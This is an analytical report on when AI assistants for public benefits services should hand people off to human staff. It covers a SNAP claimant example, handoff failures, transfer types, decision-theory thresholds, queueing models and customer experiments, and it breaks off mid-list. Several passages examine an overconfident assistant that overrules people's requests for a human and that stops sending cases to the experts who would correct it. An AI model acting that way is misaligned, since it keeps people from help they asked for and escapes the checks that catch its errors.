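# When an AI Service Should Hand a Person Off to a Human Channel

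## What a handoff is and why a person may need one

A handoff moves a person from an automated assistant to a human channel, meaning any route on which a person answers, such as a phone line, a text chat, a video call, a relay service for deaf callers, an office counter or a home visit. Engineers and call-centre managers also call this escalation or transfer. The question of when to hand off arose long ago with phone menus, but it now affects many more contacts because governments have begun to put language models (programs that answer ordinary questions in fluent text) in front of their services. The UK launched its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in the government's phone app in May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The United States followed in September with America.gov, which answers questions now and is due to take forms and applications by early 2027 (Scribner,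 *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, 2026).

Counting handoffs requires a more precise definition. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checkable programs, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the user to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, promises that a person will get in touch, or links straight to a live chat. A reply that only gives a phone number, an email address or a general support page does not count. This rule is strict for public services, where the assistant can often offer only a phone number.

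### A stopped payment, from first message to human answer

Lorna, an invented claimant, has two children and buys much of her food with SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which loads US food aid onto a card each month. On the third of the month no money arrives. The office has closed for the day, so she tells the assistant on the agency's website that her food stamps didn't come.

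Many people are in her position. Propel, which runs an app that SNAP recipients use to check their balance, says in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that about 200,000 of its 5 million monthly users have an interrupted deposit. Most interruptions come at renewal time, and people who still qualify can go weeks without the money.

Lorna's message could mean a late deposit, a broken card or a closed case. An assistant may guess and answer the wrong question, or it may give no answer. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes trials in which some people phrased their questions in ways the software could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team then had the assistant ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

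An identity check can also make a handoff necessary. The general reasons deposits stop are public, but the reason Lorna's stopped is in a notice in her case file, which she needs a login to see. Without one, she has to call or visit, according to Propel's *How to investigate your missed SNAP deposit*. A quarter of the users Propel surveyed had no account on their state's benefits portal. GOV.UK Chat avoids the problem by not handling individual cases. It warns people not to share personal information and filters out any they type anyway.

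Suppose Lorna does get in. The reason on the notice is a missing periodic report, a form that most recipients send in about six months after they apply or renew. She mailed hers three weeks ago. The assistant could now do real damage by telling her to apply again, which sounds plausible. Propel warns that a new application restarts a 30-day processing clock and can add up to a month to the wait, when a late or newly signed copy of the form might have been enough. California, for example, accepts the report up to a month late and reinstates the benefit.

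A stopped payment alone is not a reason for a handoff, because a good assistant could help many people resolve it. When Propel tried an AI chat tool on about 1,000 recipients in spring 2025, those offered help got their deposits back somewhat sooner than a control group. Propel calls the gains modest, and its staff stepped in whenever the tool detected that it could not help.

Lorna says she sent the form, but the agency's file has no trace of it, and no guidance page can settle whether she did. She asks for a person and gets a phone number. She calls in the morning, works through the menu, and hears that the lines are too busy before the call drops. On the third day a man answers. He has no record of her chat, so she has to start from the beginning. He can see that her case has closed but can't reopen it. He sends a request to a caseworker, who some days later finds the form in a pile of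 unscanned post and restores the payments.

The example above is invented, but it follows a real pattern. Propel's *A bridge to restoring benefits* describes a small pilot in Colorado in May 2026, in which a former SNAP administrator phoned seven households whose deposits had not arrived. All seven still qualified for benefits. One call went to a disabled grandmother in Denver who had mailed her renewal before the deadline. The county never recorded it and closed her case without notice, so she found out only when the money didn't arrive.

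### The reasons for a handoff

Lorna had several reasons to need a person, and other people will have different ones. There are seven main ones:

1. The person asks for it. Lorna types that she wants to talk to someone.
2. The assistant cannot do the task. A father wants a payslip added to his file, and the assistant has no access to files.
3. Only an official has the authority. A claimant missed her interview because she was in hospital, and a caseworker must decide whether to excuse it.
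4. The person disputes a decision. The notice gives the reason as a missing form, and Lorna says she posted it.
5. The person cannot use the channel. A man's phone is too old to run the agency's app.
6. The person is in distress or danger. A mother writes that there is no food in the house and that she is afraid of her partner.
7. An identity check locks the person out. The security code goes to a number the claimant gave up last year.

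Better models mostly help with the second of these. The Government Digital Service raised the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers from 76% to 90%, so presumably fewer people need a human because of a wrong answer. Software can also begin to serve people it used to exclude. Propel's tool switched to Haitian Creole when a user did, though nobody had planned for that. But software can exclude people too. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* raised the worry that GOV.UK Chat leaves out people who cannot afford a newer phone, because it runs only on iPhones with iOS 16 or later and on Android 10 or later.

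The remaining reasons for a handoff would apply even if the assistant were perfectly accurate, because they depend on what the person wants, what the law reserves to officials and what the agency has connected the assistant to. *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, by Code for America, a non-profit that builds such tools with US states, lists appeals and case reviews among the tasks where human support is essential. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat trials wanted an adviser who could see their personal information. AARP, the US organisation for older people, similarly says that many of its members want someone to look at the facts of their own Social Security case.

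A person may also never mention in the chat the reason they need a handoff. According to *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), a study of residents' views of a city's chatbot for non-emergency services, people tend to talk more with another human than with a chatbot. For example, a claimant who would tell a clerk about a violent partner may type only that she needs a new card.

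### Missed, unnecessary and failed handoffs

A missed handoff occurs when the assistant fails to transfer someone who needs a person. This would have happened to Lorna if she had followed the advice to reapply and closed the window. She would have gone weeks without food money, and the agency would later have had to process an unnecessary application.

The agency may not notice when a person gives up. Many services track their containment rate, the share of contacts that end in the automated channel, which counts people who give up along with people who got an answer. The glossary in the Massachusetts Department of Transitional Assistance's *Performance Scorecard, January 2026* (2026) lists two likely reasons for a call ending as "completed" in the automated phone menu: the client succeeded in serving themselves or hung up. By June, the department's glossary described the same measure as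 calls that the menu had fully handled and no longer mentioned hanging up.

A handoff is unnecessary when the assistant could have served the person and the person had not asked for a human, as with a man who only wanted to know his deposit date. Handing off someone who has asked for a human is never unnecessary by this definition, however easy the question. An unnecessary handoff wastes the person's time, the staff's time and the time of everyone behind him in the queue. The lost time adds up on a busy line. The UK government's announcement *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* mentions call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports the responsible department's estimate that GOV.UK Chat could deal with up to half of those calls, though this is probably generous because the department was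 promoting the tool at the time.

A handoff fails when the assistant refers someone to a human channel and the person never gets through. Under the strict rule in *SCOPE*, giving Lorna a phone number did not count as a handoff. The distinction hardly matters to her, since she followed the referral and reached nobody.

The Massachusetts Department of Transitional Assistance's *Performance Scorecard, June 2026* (2026) reports that on an average day that month, 6,167 calls ended in the automated menu and 2,893 reached the queue for staff. Another 8,172 left the menu for the queue but ended in a message about high call volume before reaching it. About 74% of the calls heading for a person therefore never reached the queue. The scorecard counts calls, so a claimant who redials five times appears five times. The 74% also leaves out callers who joined the queue but hung up before anyone answered.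 Many people evidently went in person instead, because "speak to staff" was the most common reason for visiting a local office, accounting for 21,538 of the 65,572 reasons that staff recorded.

Massachusetts was running an ordinary phone menu on that line, but most callers would still reach nobody if a better assistant sent them to the same queue at exactly the right moment. One error can also lead to another, because every unnecessary handoff takes a place in the queue that someone else needed. Weighing these errors against each other is a problem for decision theory.

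### Cold and warm transfers

When Lorna finally reached a clerk, she had to explain her case again because she had been given a cold transfer, which moves the person without the case details. A warm transfer passes the details along too. Both terms come from telephone work. Ramapo College (2026), in a guide to its office phones, recommends warm transfers for complex issues, so that callers need not repeat their story, and cold (or "blind") transfers for quick redirects. Google Cloud's *Transfer calls* explains that cold transfers can easily become failed handoffs, because the agent leaves the call at once without checking that anybody picks up.

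Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers online and found that they preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. The preference may be stronger in a benefits office, because a claimant with three documents and a disputed date to explain has more to repeat than someone returning a kettle. The survey covered customer service in general and did not test this.

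The same paper models a service desk mathematically and assumes that a chatbot that fails must always transfer cold. The assumption comes from a 2023 industry report and looks dated now that a language model can summarise a conversation in seconds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends that the summary include the person's original request word for word, what the assistant has tried, where things stand, the reason for the handoff with the evidence for it, enough saved detail to carry on without restarting, and next steps that the reader can recognise as suggestions. Lorna's summary might be four lines long, and the most useful detail would be that she posted the form three weeks ago and disputes the closure.

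The obstacle to a handoff is more often technical. An assistant that filters out personal details, as GOV.UK Chat does, has little information about the case to pass on, and one with no link to the staff's system can't send them what it has. The Government Digital Service is working towards handing users over to departments' support staff within the same chat, which it describes as a longer-term aim.

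### A person who answers and a person who reviews

Two people dealt with Lorna's case, but only the caseworker could correct the decision. The clerk answered her question, while the caseworker reviewed the decision, which means looking at the facts again with the power to change the outcome. Agencies and their critics tend to use phrases like "talk to a human" for both kinds of help, but an agency can have plenty of staff answering questions and still offer very little review.

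USAGov, the US government's general information service, is a clear example of contact without review. Its live chat agents work weekdays from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern Time and answer questions or direct people to the right agency. They ask people not to share personal information such as Social Security numbers. This is a reasonable service, but its agents cannot find a person's lost form.

New York State ran into the same limit when it tried adding live chat to Wanda, the virtual assistant for WIC, a food programme for mothers and young children. Code for America, which worked on the pilot, found that applicants wanted action more than information. Local agencies run the programme, so the state's chat agents had no access to the case systems and often had to refer people onward. Reaching a human was therefore not always enough, and the partners decided to spend the money on a better chatbot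 instead.

A review usually requires a separate step, too. New York City's *Did your SNAP benefits stop because of work rules?* tells people to contact the city's benefits agency directly and request a review. Someone who calls but doesn't use the word "review" may get an explanation of the decision without having it reconsidered.

Even a person with access to the file can make mistakes. GBH's *With new federal rules state is struggling to help people* (2026) describes a Massachusetts recipient named Lively who could not reach their usual caseworker at renewal. A supervisor did the interview and, by Lively's account, missed some of the information or got it wrong, and the benefit stopped. Lively spent two months making phone calls and office visits to get it back. Tucson Spotlight's *Cochise County families face months-long DES delays* reports that officials in Arizona told Lilliana Dominguez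 they had no record of her renewal papers, and that she then found proof she had submitted them. Both people had reached the agency, but they still needed someone who would check the file against the evidence and correct it.

### How a benefits office differs from a shop

Much of the research on handoffs comes from shops, banks and airlines. What it shows about the mechanics applies fairly well in other settings, where people also wait in queues and dislike repeating themselves, but the incentives of those businesses are a poor guide to incentives elsewhere.

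In Dada and colleagues' model, each customer chooses between a live agent, a chatbot and an "outside option" of leaving, and the firm earns revenue only from the customers it attracts and serves. They find that adding a chatbot can improve service, in good part because better service attracts more customers. Lorna has no outside option, because only one agency can restore her SNAP. The agency will not lose revenue if she gives up, and its phone figures may even look better. So the finding does not apply to a benefits agency unless something else, such as a legal duty or a published target, gives it the incentive to improve service that competition gives the firm in the model.

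The money is also different in kind. The average SNAP payment in Massachusetts in June 2026 was $312 a month per household, or about $10 a day, and 66% of the households receiving it had countable income below the federal poverty level. At that level, a missed payment means missed meals. One mother in Propel's Colorado pilot had a letter promising $685 on May 3, but by the time the caller reached her she had pawned her laptop to buy gas and milk. The people calling are often less able to cope with a bad call in other ways too. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* points out that people who call Social Security's phone line tend to be older, disabled or otherwise vulnerable.

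Many households have recently had reason to call. Axios' *Food banks confront growing SNAP gap* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, that SNAP participation fell by more than 4.5 million people between July 2025 and April 2026. Eligibility rules changed during that period, and the figure includes both people who no longer qualify and people who lost a form, so it doesn't measure bad handoffs.

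Finally, deadlines in a benefits case carry legal force, so an apology may not make up for a late answer as it could in a shop. Mass Law Reform Institute (2025) advises claimants in Massachusetts that anyone whose SNAP is wrongly cut off has a right to a fair hearing, and that if they appeal before the cut takes effect, the benefit should continue at its old level until the decision. Continued payment is not available to people who lose SNAP after a recertification, the full renewal that typically comes once a year. Under the appeal deadline, Lorna would have been too late to keep her payments going, because she noticed only when the money failed to arrive. If she had asked an assistant about the agency's notice a fortnight earlier, and it had explained the form correctly but neither mentioned the appeal nor passed her to someone who would, she could have lost the right to be paid during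 her appeal.

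## How decision theory sets the point of handoff

No assistant can be certain that it has understood a case like Lorna's, so someone has to decide how much certainty is enough. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, does this by assigning a loss to each possible error according to how bad it would be, calculating the average loss from each action, and choosing the action with the lower average.

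### The basic threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply this to an AI agent that must either act on its own prediction or pass the case to a human. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is right. Passing the case on always costs c_l, the price of the human's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and a larger amount, c_w, if it is wrong, so acting costs (1 − *p*) × c_w on average. A handoff is cheaper whenever c_l is less than that, which rearranges to:

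hand off when *p* < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the handoff threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs 4 times as much as a handoff, the agent should hand off when its chance of being right is below 75%. The threshold rises to 95% if an error costs 20 times as much, and to 98% if it costs 50 times as much.

The first theorem shows that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other. At the threshold, acting and handing off have the same expected cost. With a lower threshold, the agent acts in some cases where the expected damage exceeds the cost of a handoff, and with a higher one, it hands off some cases it could have handled at a lower expected cost. The proof assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that when it puts its chance of being right at 80%, it is right about 80% of the time.

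The second theorem covers an agent whose confidence is off by a constant amount. Suppose errors cost 4 times as much as handoffs, and the agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points. It hands off when its confidence is below 75%, which means its true chance of being right is below 65%. When the true chance is between 65% and 75%, the agent answers people it should hand off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

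Small biases do little harm because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near the threshold. The harm per case grows with distance from the threshold. If cases are spread evenly over the range, the total harm grows with the square of the bias, so a bias of 20 points does four times as much harm as one of 10.

Overconfidence and underconfidence hurt different people, though. An overconfident assistant harms claimants by giving more wrong answers, while an underconfident one fills the queue, which burdens the staff and everyone waiting. The formula adds these harms together without regard to who bears them. This matters in practice because language models differ widely in how they rate their own accuracy and in when they hand off.

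### When the person may never get through

The theorems assume that every handoff works and has the same cost, but neither assumption holds at a benefits office. This report adds its own extension for failed handoffs. Let *L* be the loss from an unmet need, *s* the cost of staff time, *d* the loss from waiting, and *a* the chance that the person never gets through. For now, the extension assumes that a human, once reached, solves the problem.

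If the assistant answers, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it hands off, somebody pays for the staff time and the wait, and there is still a chance *a* of losing *L*, which comes to *s* + *d* + *aL*. Comparing the two gives:

hand off when *p* < 1 − *a* − (*s* + *d*)/*L*

Suppose the loss is $400, somewhat more than the average monthly SNAP payment in Massachusetts, and a handoff costs $8 in staff time and $12 for the wait. The threshold is 0.95 if everyone handed off reaches a person, but it drops to 0.70 if a quarter of them never do.

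The formula simplifies by counting the cost of staff time even when nobody picks up, but correcting this only moves the 0.70 threshold to 0.705. Its assumption that a human will solve the problem matters more, and it can be wrong, as it was when Lorna's first clerk could not reopen her case. If staff resolve nine in ten of the cases that reach them, the two thresholds become 0.85 and 0.625.

The third simplification, probably the most important, is that a wrong answer and an unanswered call both cost *L*. A wrong answer can do more harm, because someone who believes it stops trying and may miss a deadline, while a person who can't get through knows the problem is still there. If a wrong answer costs $800 and an unanswered call $400, the threshold for a line that fails a quarter of people goes back up to 0.85.

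The 74% failure rate on the Massachusetts phone line would also be the wrong number to use for *a*, because it is measured per call and *a* is measured per person. If each attempt were independent, someone who called five times would have about a 22% chance of never getting through. The true figure would be higher because a busy period can outlast several calls. Each redial also adds to *d*.

The formula can mislead. The table below uses the original costs and a question the assistant has a 75% chance of answering correctly.

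| Chance of never getting through | Threshold | Assistant's action | Person's and agency's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | Hands off | $20 |
| 10% | 0.85 | Hands off | $60 |
| 25% | 0.70 | Answers | $100 |
| 50% | 0.45 | Answers | $100 |

As the phone line gets worse, the assistant hands off fewer people, and once 95% of people fail to get through, it hands off nobody. Each of these decisions is correct given the state of the line, because a handoff doesn't help someone who can't get through. The problem starts when the agency treats the state of the line as something it can't change. Fewer handoffs mean fewer calls and a higher containment rate, which can weaken the case for hiring more staff. Meanwhile, the expected loss for the person in the table has risen from $20 to $100, and no phone statistic includes that increase.

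An agency could guard against this by calculating the threshold twice, once with the real value of *a* and once with *a* set to zero. Anyone who falls between the two thresholds needed a person and didn't get one because the queue was too long. Counting those people would give the agency a measure of its staff shortage that doesn't shrink when callers give up.

### Adding the queue

So far *a* and *d* have been fixed, but they depend on how many people the assistant hands off. Researchers first studied this dependence in telephone systems. In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) combined predictions of which calls would fail with a model of the call centre's volume and service times, to replace the ad hoc rules companies were using.

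Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, studied VoiceDialer, a speech system that handled directory calls inside Microsoft. In about 60,000 logged sessions, 45% of callers were put through to the right person, 25% pressed a key for an operator, and 13% hung up. The researchers trained models to predict, after each thing the caller said, how the call would end and how long it would take. Under their rule, the system transfers the caller when carrying on, including any later wait for an operator, is expected to take longer than joining the operator queue now.

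Horvitz and Paek simulated the rule on callers who had eventually asked for an operator. With no queue, the system would have transferred all of them before they asked. As the assumed wait rose towards two minutes, the share transferred early fell along an S-shaped curve. The table above shows the same behaviour. Horvitz and Paek present it as an advantage, since taking a chance on the machine makes sense when operators are scarce. That is reasonable for a company directory, where a failed attempt wastes a minute or two.

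They also sketched a fuller model that includes a penalty for the chance that a caller hangs up in the queue, similar to *aL* above, but they did not have the data to fit it. Their simpler rule assumes that one more transfer does not meaningfully change the wait.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) drop that assumption in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They consider a social platform choosing which posts to send to human reviewers. Facebook, for example, had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Under their rule, the system sends a post for review only if the expected loss the review would avoid is greater than the delay it would impose on other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

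They give two reasons why a fixed threshold does badly. Arrivals and staffing vary, so a threshold that suits a quiet hour sends reviewers more posts than they can handle in a busy one. A threshold based on the average harm of a type of post also doesn't account for how much harm varies within that type. Reviewers may do more good checking posts that are usually harmless but occasionally terrible than posts that are all mildly doubtful. A benefits office has the same problem with questions about notices, because most are routine but a few involve an appeal deadline that runs out tomorrow.

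The comparison has limits because the model has no equivalent of a person hanging up. Its nearest equivalent to an appeal deadline is a post's lifetime, after which a review is pointless.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) puts the queue back into a threshold of the original form. It replaces the fixed cost of a handoff with M(*b*), the cost of adding one more case when *b* are already waiting. This cost includes the expert's time and all the extra waiting that the new case causes later. The system should hand off when *p* < 1 − M(*b*)/c_e, where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer.

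Faster experts raise this threshold, and a longer queue lowers it. When the queue is full, the system hands nobody off. The simulations use a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 for each round of waiting. If experts clear every case immediately, the threshold is 0.75. If they finish a case in only 35% of rounds, it never goes above 0.69, even with nobody waiting. Keeping more people on a bad line is therefore the optimal policy for a system that cannot change its staffing, so the trap does not come from a mistake in the formula.

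Saketos and colleagues identify a second problem, which makes the first one worse. The system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert checks it, and experts see only the cases it hands off. If its early estimate of its own accuracy is too high, it stops handing off the cases that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy until enough expert verdicts have come in. On a set of medical questions, a system that trusted the model's confidence score without adjusting it had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best learning method.

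When both problems occur in a benefits office, a worsening phone line leads to fewer handoffs, so the agency learns less about the assistant's mistakes. The agency could still learn about them by having staff check a random sample of the conversations that the assistant did not hand off.

With too few staff, no handoff threshold can stop the queue from growing. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) states that the work left over when the chatbot does all it can must fit within the human hours available. Suppose 100 people an hour contact an agency, the chatbot can resolve at most 70 of their requests, and each of the other 30 people needs ten minutes with a clerk. That is 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy five clerks. With only four, the queue grows for as long as people keep joining it.

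The limit also moves. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an automated system whose reliability drifts, so that the same confidence score comes to mean a higher risk of error. The safe response is to hand off more cases, and the queue can absorb some of them for a while. But if drift and arrivals are high enough together, no policy can both maintain the safety standard and keep the queue from growing indefinitely. A change in eligibility rules could easily push a benefits agency past that point, because it makes the assistant's knowledge out of date and increases calls at the same time.

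Queues affect how a handoff is made as well as when. In the model by Dada and colleagues, a live agent acts as a gatekeeper who handles requests first, solving some and passing the rest to an expert. After each failed attempt, the agent can try again or make a warm or cold transfer. A warm transfer ties up the agent until an expert is free, so the more the firm earns per hour of agent time, the more it prefers cold transfers.

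A chatbot can change this calculation by taking over simple requests from the agents. In one worked example, the best design without a chatbot has three agents who make a cold transfer whenever their first attempt fails. With a chatbot, the best design has two agents who never transfer anyone. The firm uses part of the saving to improve service and part to cut a job, choosing the split that yields the most profit.

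### Who sets the costs

The most obvious objection is that the agency chooses the numbers, even though it is the claimant who suffers from the errors. Wang and Rachev define the cost of an automated error as the operator's expected liability, regulatory penalty or damage to reputation. In the fuller model that Horvitz and Paek sketched, a caller hanging up counts as a cost to the organisation running the line.

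The threshold depends heavily on whose costs are counted. In the earlier example, with a line that always works, it was 0.95. Suppose the agency counts only its own costs, which are $8 in staff time for a handoff and $40 in repeat calls and paperwork when the assistant is wrong. The threshold falls to 0.80. If an error costs the agency only $10, it falls to 0.20, and at $8 or less the assistant never hands anyone off. In all of these cases, an error still costs the claimant $400.

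Firms can even gain from a bad handoff. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, analyse customer service in which the first agent has little authority to pay out. Customers who want more have to escalate the claim, and the firm keeps the money when some decide it isn't worth the hassle. A general-audience article on the research, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes a call centre whose agents could offer a replacement or the status of an order. Anyone who insisted on a refund had to call the US headquarters during business hours.

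One defence of this is that hassle discourages illegitimate and less serious complaints, according to a summary from the University of Minnesota, where Zhu teaches. Hassle might filter benefit claims too, but only if people with good claims are willing and able to put up with more of it than people with weak ones. *Why is customer service so bad?* cites evidence that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs than other customers. A disabled person with a valid benefit claim may well give up before a healthy person with a weak one.

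The objection is good, but it concerns the rule's inputs, and an agency could use the claimant's losses instead of its own. Those losses are hard to estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat costs as known and fixed, which real costs often are not. For example, the same missed payment does far more harm to a household with no savings than to one with savings.

Horvitz and Paek suggest asking callers what they would pay to avoid a frustrating call. That would be a poor method here, because people with almost no money can't offer much, however badly they need help. A better method would start from what the person stands to lose: the size of the payment, how long it would take to restore, and any right that lapses in the meantime. These estimates would be rough, but an agency that picks a threshold by feel still implicitly chooses a value for *L*, and claimants' advocates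 can't challenge that value unless they can see it.

### When someone asks for a person

The other objection is harder to answer with better numbers. When Lorna types that she wants to talk to someone, the assistant could treat her request as evidence. People who ask for a human are presumably more likely to have a problem it can't solve, so it would lower *p* and apply the threshold as before. On another view, Lorna has a claim to speak to someone, and the agency should honour it without first calculating whether she needs to.

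There are good reasons for the second view. If the threshold is 0.95 and the assistant puts its chance of being right at 0.97, the first approach keeps Lorna talking to software against her will. The 0.97 is the software's own estimate, and she may be asking for a person because she doubts it. An overconfident assistant would wrongly overrule some requests, and its own estimates would support each refusal. She may also want something other than a correct answer, such as a chance to dispute the decision. VoiceDialer's callers could press a key for an operator, and the rule that Horvitz and Paek tested only transferred some of them sooner.

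The argument against honouring every request for a person is that staff time is scarce, so each request the agency honours makes other people wait longer. If 30 people are in line for one clerk, a ten-minute call about a deposit date adds 300 minutes to their combined wait, and some of them may have no food in the house. If requests for a person exceed what the staff can handle, the condition from Montanari and colleagues applies and no rule can honour them all, so an agency that promises a person to everyone who asks can guarantee only a place in the queue.

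This is a strong argument for managing the queue. The agency can take urgent cases first, offer callbacks, and tell people how long the wait is. The assistant can give its answer while they wait, and many people with simple questions will probably take it and leave the queue. The same argument is much weaker as a reason to refuse a request for a person or hide the phone number, since people who know the wait can judge for themselves whether a conversation is worth it. The threshold would then apply only to people who have not asked for a person.

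The agency is also partly responsible for the shortage of clerks. Horvitz and Paek treat the number of operators as fixed when deciding about a single call, but point out that an organisation can use the same models to decide how many operators to employ. In the $400 example, cutting the chance of never getting through from 25% to zero saves $100 for each person handed off. Answering the extra calls takes about $2 of staff time per person handed off, or several times that if the agency also pays for clerks to be free at busy hours. These figures are only illustrative, but if the real ones are similar, the agency should hire more clerks before it lowers the threshold.

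## What experiments show about people who are passed from a bot to a human

Horvitz and Paek's rule for transferring callers compares expected times, so it treats a minute in a queue as no worse than a minute with the machine. It also assumes that an operator can help as much after a long failed attempt as after a short one. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions, although most participants were shoppers or paid volunteers, and only one set of experiments recruited people on benefits.

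### Choosing between a bot and a queue

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, who also built the service-desk model, studied customers in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025). They first asked 400 people to recall a recent contact with customer service. Across two waves of the survey, 77% to 79% of chatbot users had got through in under a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of people who used a live agent. But the chatbots resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while the agents resolved 79% to 87%. Satisfaction averaged 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for agents.

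These figures rely on people's memories, and people may take harder problems to one channel than to the other, so they don't show how well a bot and a person would handle the same request. They do show that customers think they are choosing between a quick channel that often fails and a slow one that usually works.

Kagan and colleagues then had people make that choice and experience the outcome. In Channel A, the participant waits in line for a server who always solves the problem. Channel B works like a simple gatekeeper. It has no line, but its server succeeds only with a stated probability. After a failure, the participant waits in line for a second stage of service, which always works.

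If every stage takes 20 seconds, Channel A takes 40 seconds. Channel B takes 20 seconds if the server succeeds and 60 if it fails, so it averages 40 seconds at a 50% success rate, 30 at 75%, and 50 at 25%. Each participant made 33 such choices in three sets of 11. One set varied the success rate, another the length of the bot stage, and the third the wait after a failure. In each set, Channel A was faster on average in five choices, Channel B in five, and the two tied in one, so a person who cared only about average time would pick Channel B about 5.5 times out of 11.

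Participants earned a fixed fee, so their incentive was to save time. After they had made all their choices, the computer picked three at random, and they had to sit through those three in real time before they could leave with their money. A parallel version doubled all the durations.

### Dislike of risk and dislike of transfer

When Channel B was faster on average, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than predicted for people trying to save time. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion. To find out what caused it, they ran versions of the experiment with some of the possible causes removed.

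The simplest version of the experiment didn't mention bots or people, and it removed chance by always giving Channel B both stages of service, with durations adjusted to keep the average times the same. The only remaining reason to avoid Channel B was that its service came in two parts with a wait between them. Participants still chose it only 4.47 times out of 11, or 4.32 times when the durations were doubled. This is transfer aversion, a dislike of being passed along even when the total time is known and the transfer doesn't make it longer.

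Another version reintroduced chance, still without labels. Channel B again became clearly less popular, which Kagan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Many people would accept a longer average wait if they could know how long it would be.

The full version called the channels "Live Agent" and "Chatbot". With short durations, the labels made no detectable difference. With the doubled durations, they lowered the share of people choosing the chatbot somewhat further, though this result was barely statistically significant. In separate tests where the bot and the human offered exactly the same service, people showed no preference, with 56 of 113 choosing the human in one test and 49 of 100 in the other. People therefore seemed to mind software only when it was also the stage that might fail and failure would take more of their time.

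Participants disliked the bot more when the experiment was more realistic. When research assistants played the live agents over a real chat tool, participants chose the chatbot about 7 percentage points less often than when clicks stood in for the agent. The effect was about 10 points when participants dealing with the "agent" had to hold down a button throughout, which made the two channels feel more different. A test that uses only labels may understate how strongly people react to an actual bot.

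The main lesson for an assistant that hands people off is that the transfer itself is a burden, in addition to the wait. The term *d* in the threshold formula covers only the wait. Once a person is talking to an assistant that can't help, the added burden is unavoidable, but an agency can prevent it at the start. Someone who already knows she needs a caseworker, because she wants to dispute a closure, should be able to go straight to the human queue.

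The result might not hold at a benefits office, because Channel A in the experiment always solved the problem. On the Massachusetts phone line, most calls heading for a person ended before they reached the queue, so a claimant who avoids the bot also takes a risk. Risk aversion might then push people towards the bot, or towards the local office, where they can at least see the queue. The stakes in the experiment were also tiny, since the choices differed by seconds. Doubling the durations cut the use of Channel B by 4.4 percentage points on average, which suggests that aversion grows with the stakes, but nobody can extrapolate from 80 seconds at a keyboard to a month without money for food.

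### What made people more willing to try the bot

Kagan and colleagues tested two remedies on another 427 participants. The more successful one was showing people the average total time in each channel. When durations were long, participants chose the chatbot up to 20 percentage points more often. The information had no significant effect when durations were short, perhaps because people were already choosing the bot fairly often.

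The other remedy tested was a candid chatbot, which admitted when it couldn't solve a problem, while the comparison version always offered a solution, right or wrong. With short durations, people chose the candid bot more often, by 5 to 10 percentage points in the choices where using the bot saved time. With long durations, candour made no difference. Candour would matter more in a benefits case, because a wrong answer in the experiment wasted only a few seconds.

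The researchers modelled a third remedy but did not test it experimentally: giving people whom the bot has failed a slightly shorter wait than people who went directly to the agent. In the model, a wait 10% shorter cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, and all three remedies together cut them by up to 19.7%. The savings were largest on moderately busy lines. They shrank on very congested lines, as many benefits lines are, because the long wait had already driven people to the bot. Giving bot users priority also lengthens the wait for anyone who can't use the bot at all, which is a drawback in a public service.

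The abstract of the journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, keeps the finding of gatekeeper aversion but does not mention the remedies. It emphasises that a firm adding a chatbot needs to rethink investment, staffing and queues together. For a public agency, the remedies are valuable for a different reason. Telling people how long each channel takes and what the bot can't do helps them choose well, even if some then choose to queue for a human.

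### The Alibaba experiment

Laboratory participants make choices about handoffs, but they have no real problem for a worker to solve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied real handoffs on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Their experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024.

Alibaba assigned the workers at random, using their employee IDs. For the first two weeks of August, everyone worked as usual. From August 15 to 31, the 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an AI system that handled some of their chats, while the 345 in the control group worked without it. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two periods, so lasting differences between workers or a busy week across the whole site should not distort the comparison.

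The system used a language model to identify the problem, ask follow-up questions and work through the company's standard procedures. Alibaba let it take only standardised problems, and these "AI-eligible" chats made up 5.8% of the total. The treated workers watched over them while handling all their other chats themselves. A chat could pass from the AI to the worker in three ways:

- **Technical:** a monitoring algorithm detected that the customer's request had gone beyond what the system could do.
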